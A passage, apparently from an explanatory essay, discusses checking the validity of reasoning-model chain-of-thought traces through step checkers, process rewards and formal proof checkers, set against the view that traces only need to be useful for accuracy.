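The most direct response is to check the steps as well as the answer. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the traces with right answers are valid, and that a checker passes 90% of the valid traces and 20% of the invalid ones. It would keep 76% of the traces with right answers (72% valid and 4% invalid), so about 95% of the traces it kept would be valid.

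For Semi-CoT, He and colleagues recommend this kind of checking, but a checker has to compare each step with the question. On iGSM's hardest problems, a checker that looked only for format and arithmetic errors would have passed about half of the invalid traces. A model that checks its own steps may also repeat its own misunderstandings. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5, two prominent reasoning models, do not reward individual steps. Valmeekam and colleagues see a hint in DeepSeek's tests that rewarding individual steps could be counterproductive.

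A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so for accepted proofs the second factor in the decomposition is 1. This guarantee doesn't extend to any informal reasoning the model wrote before the proof. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and many questions have no formal version.

Others reply that a trace only needs to be useful. *Position* (2025), which objects to treating traces as a record of thinking, reports that training other models on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the best accuracy, although people rated those traces lowest for interpretability and predictability. The lightly scrambled iGSM traces also support this view, since they worked as well as valid ones. But traces from other problems were useless there, so a useful trace still had to contain most of the calculation. Useful traces may be enough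 for a developer who only wants accurate answers, but anyone who reads them to catch mistakes needs valid steps that the answer depends on.
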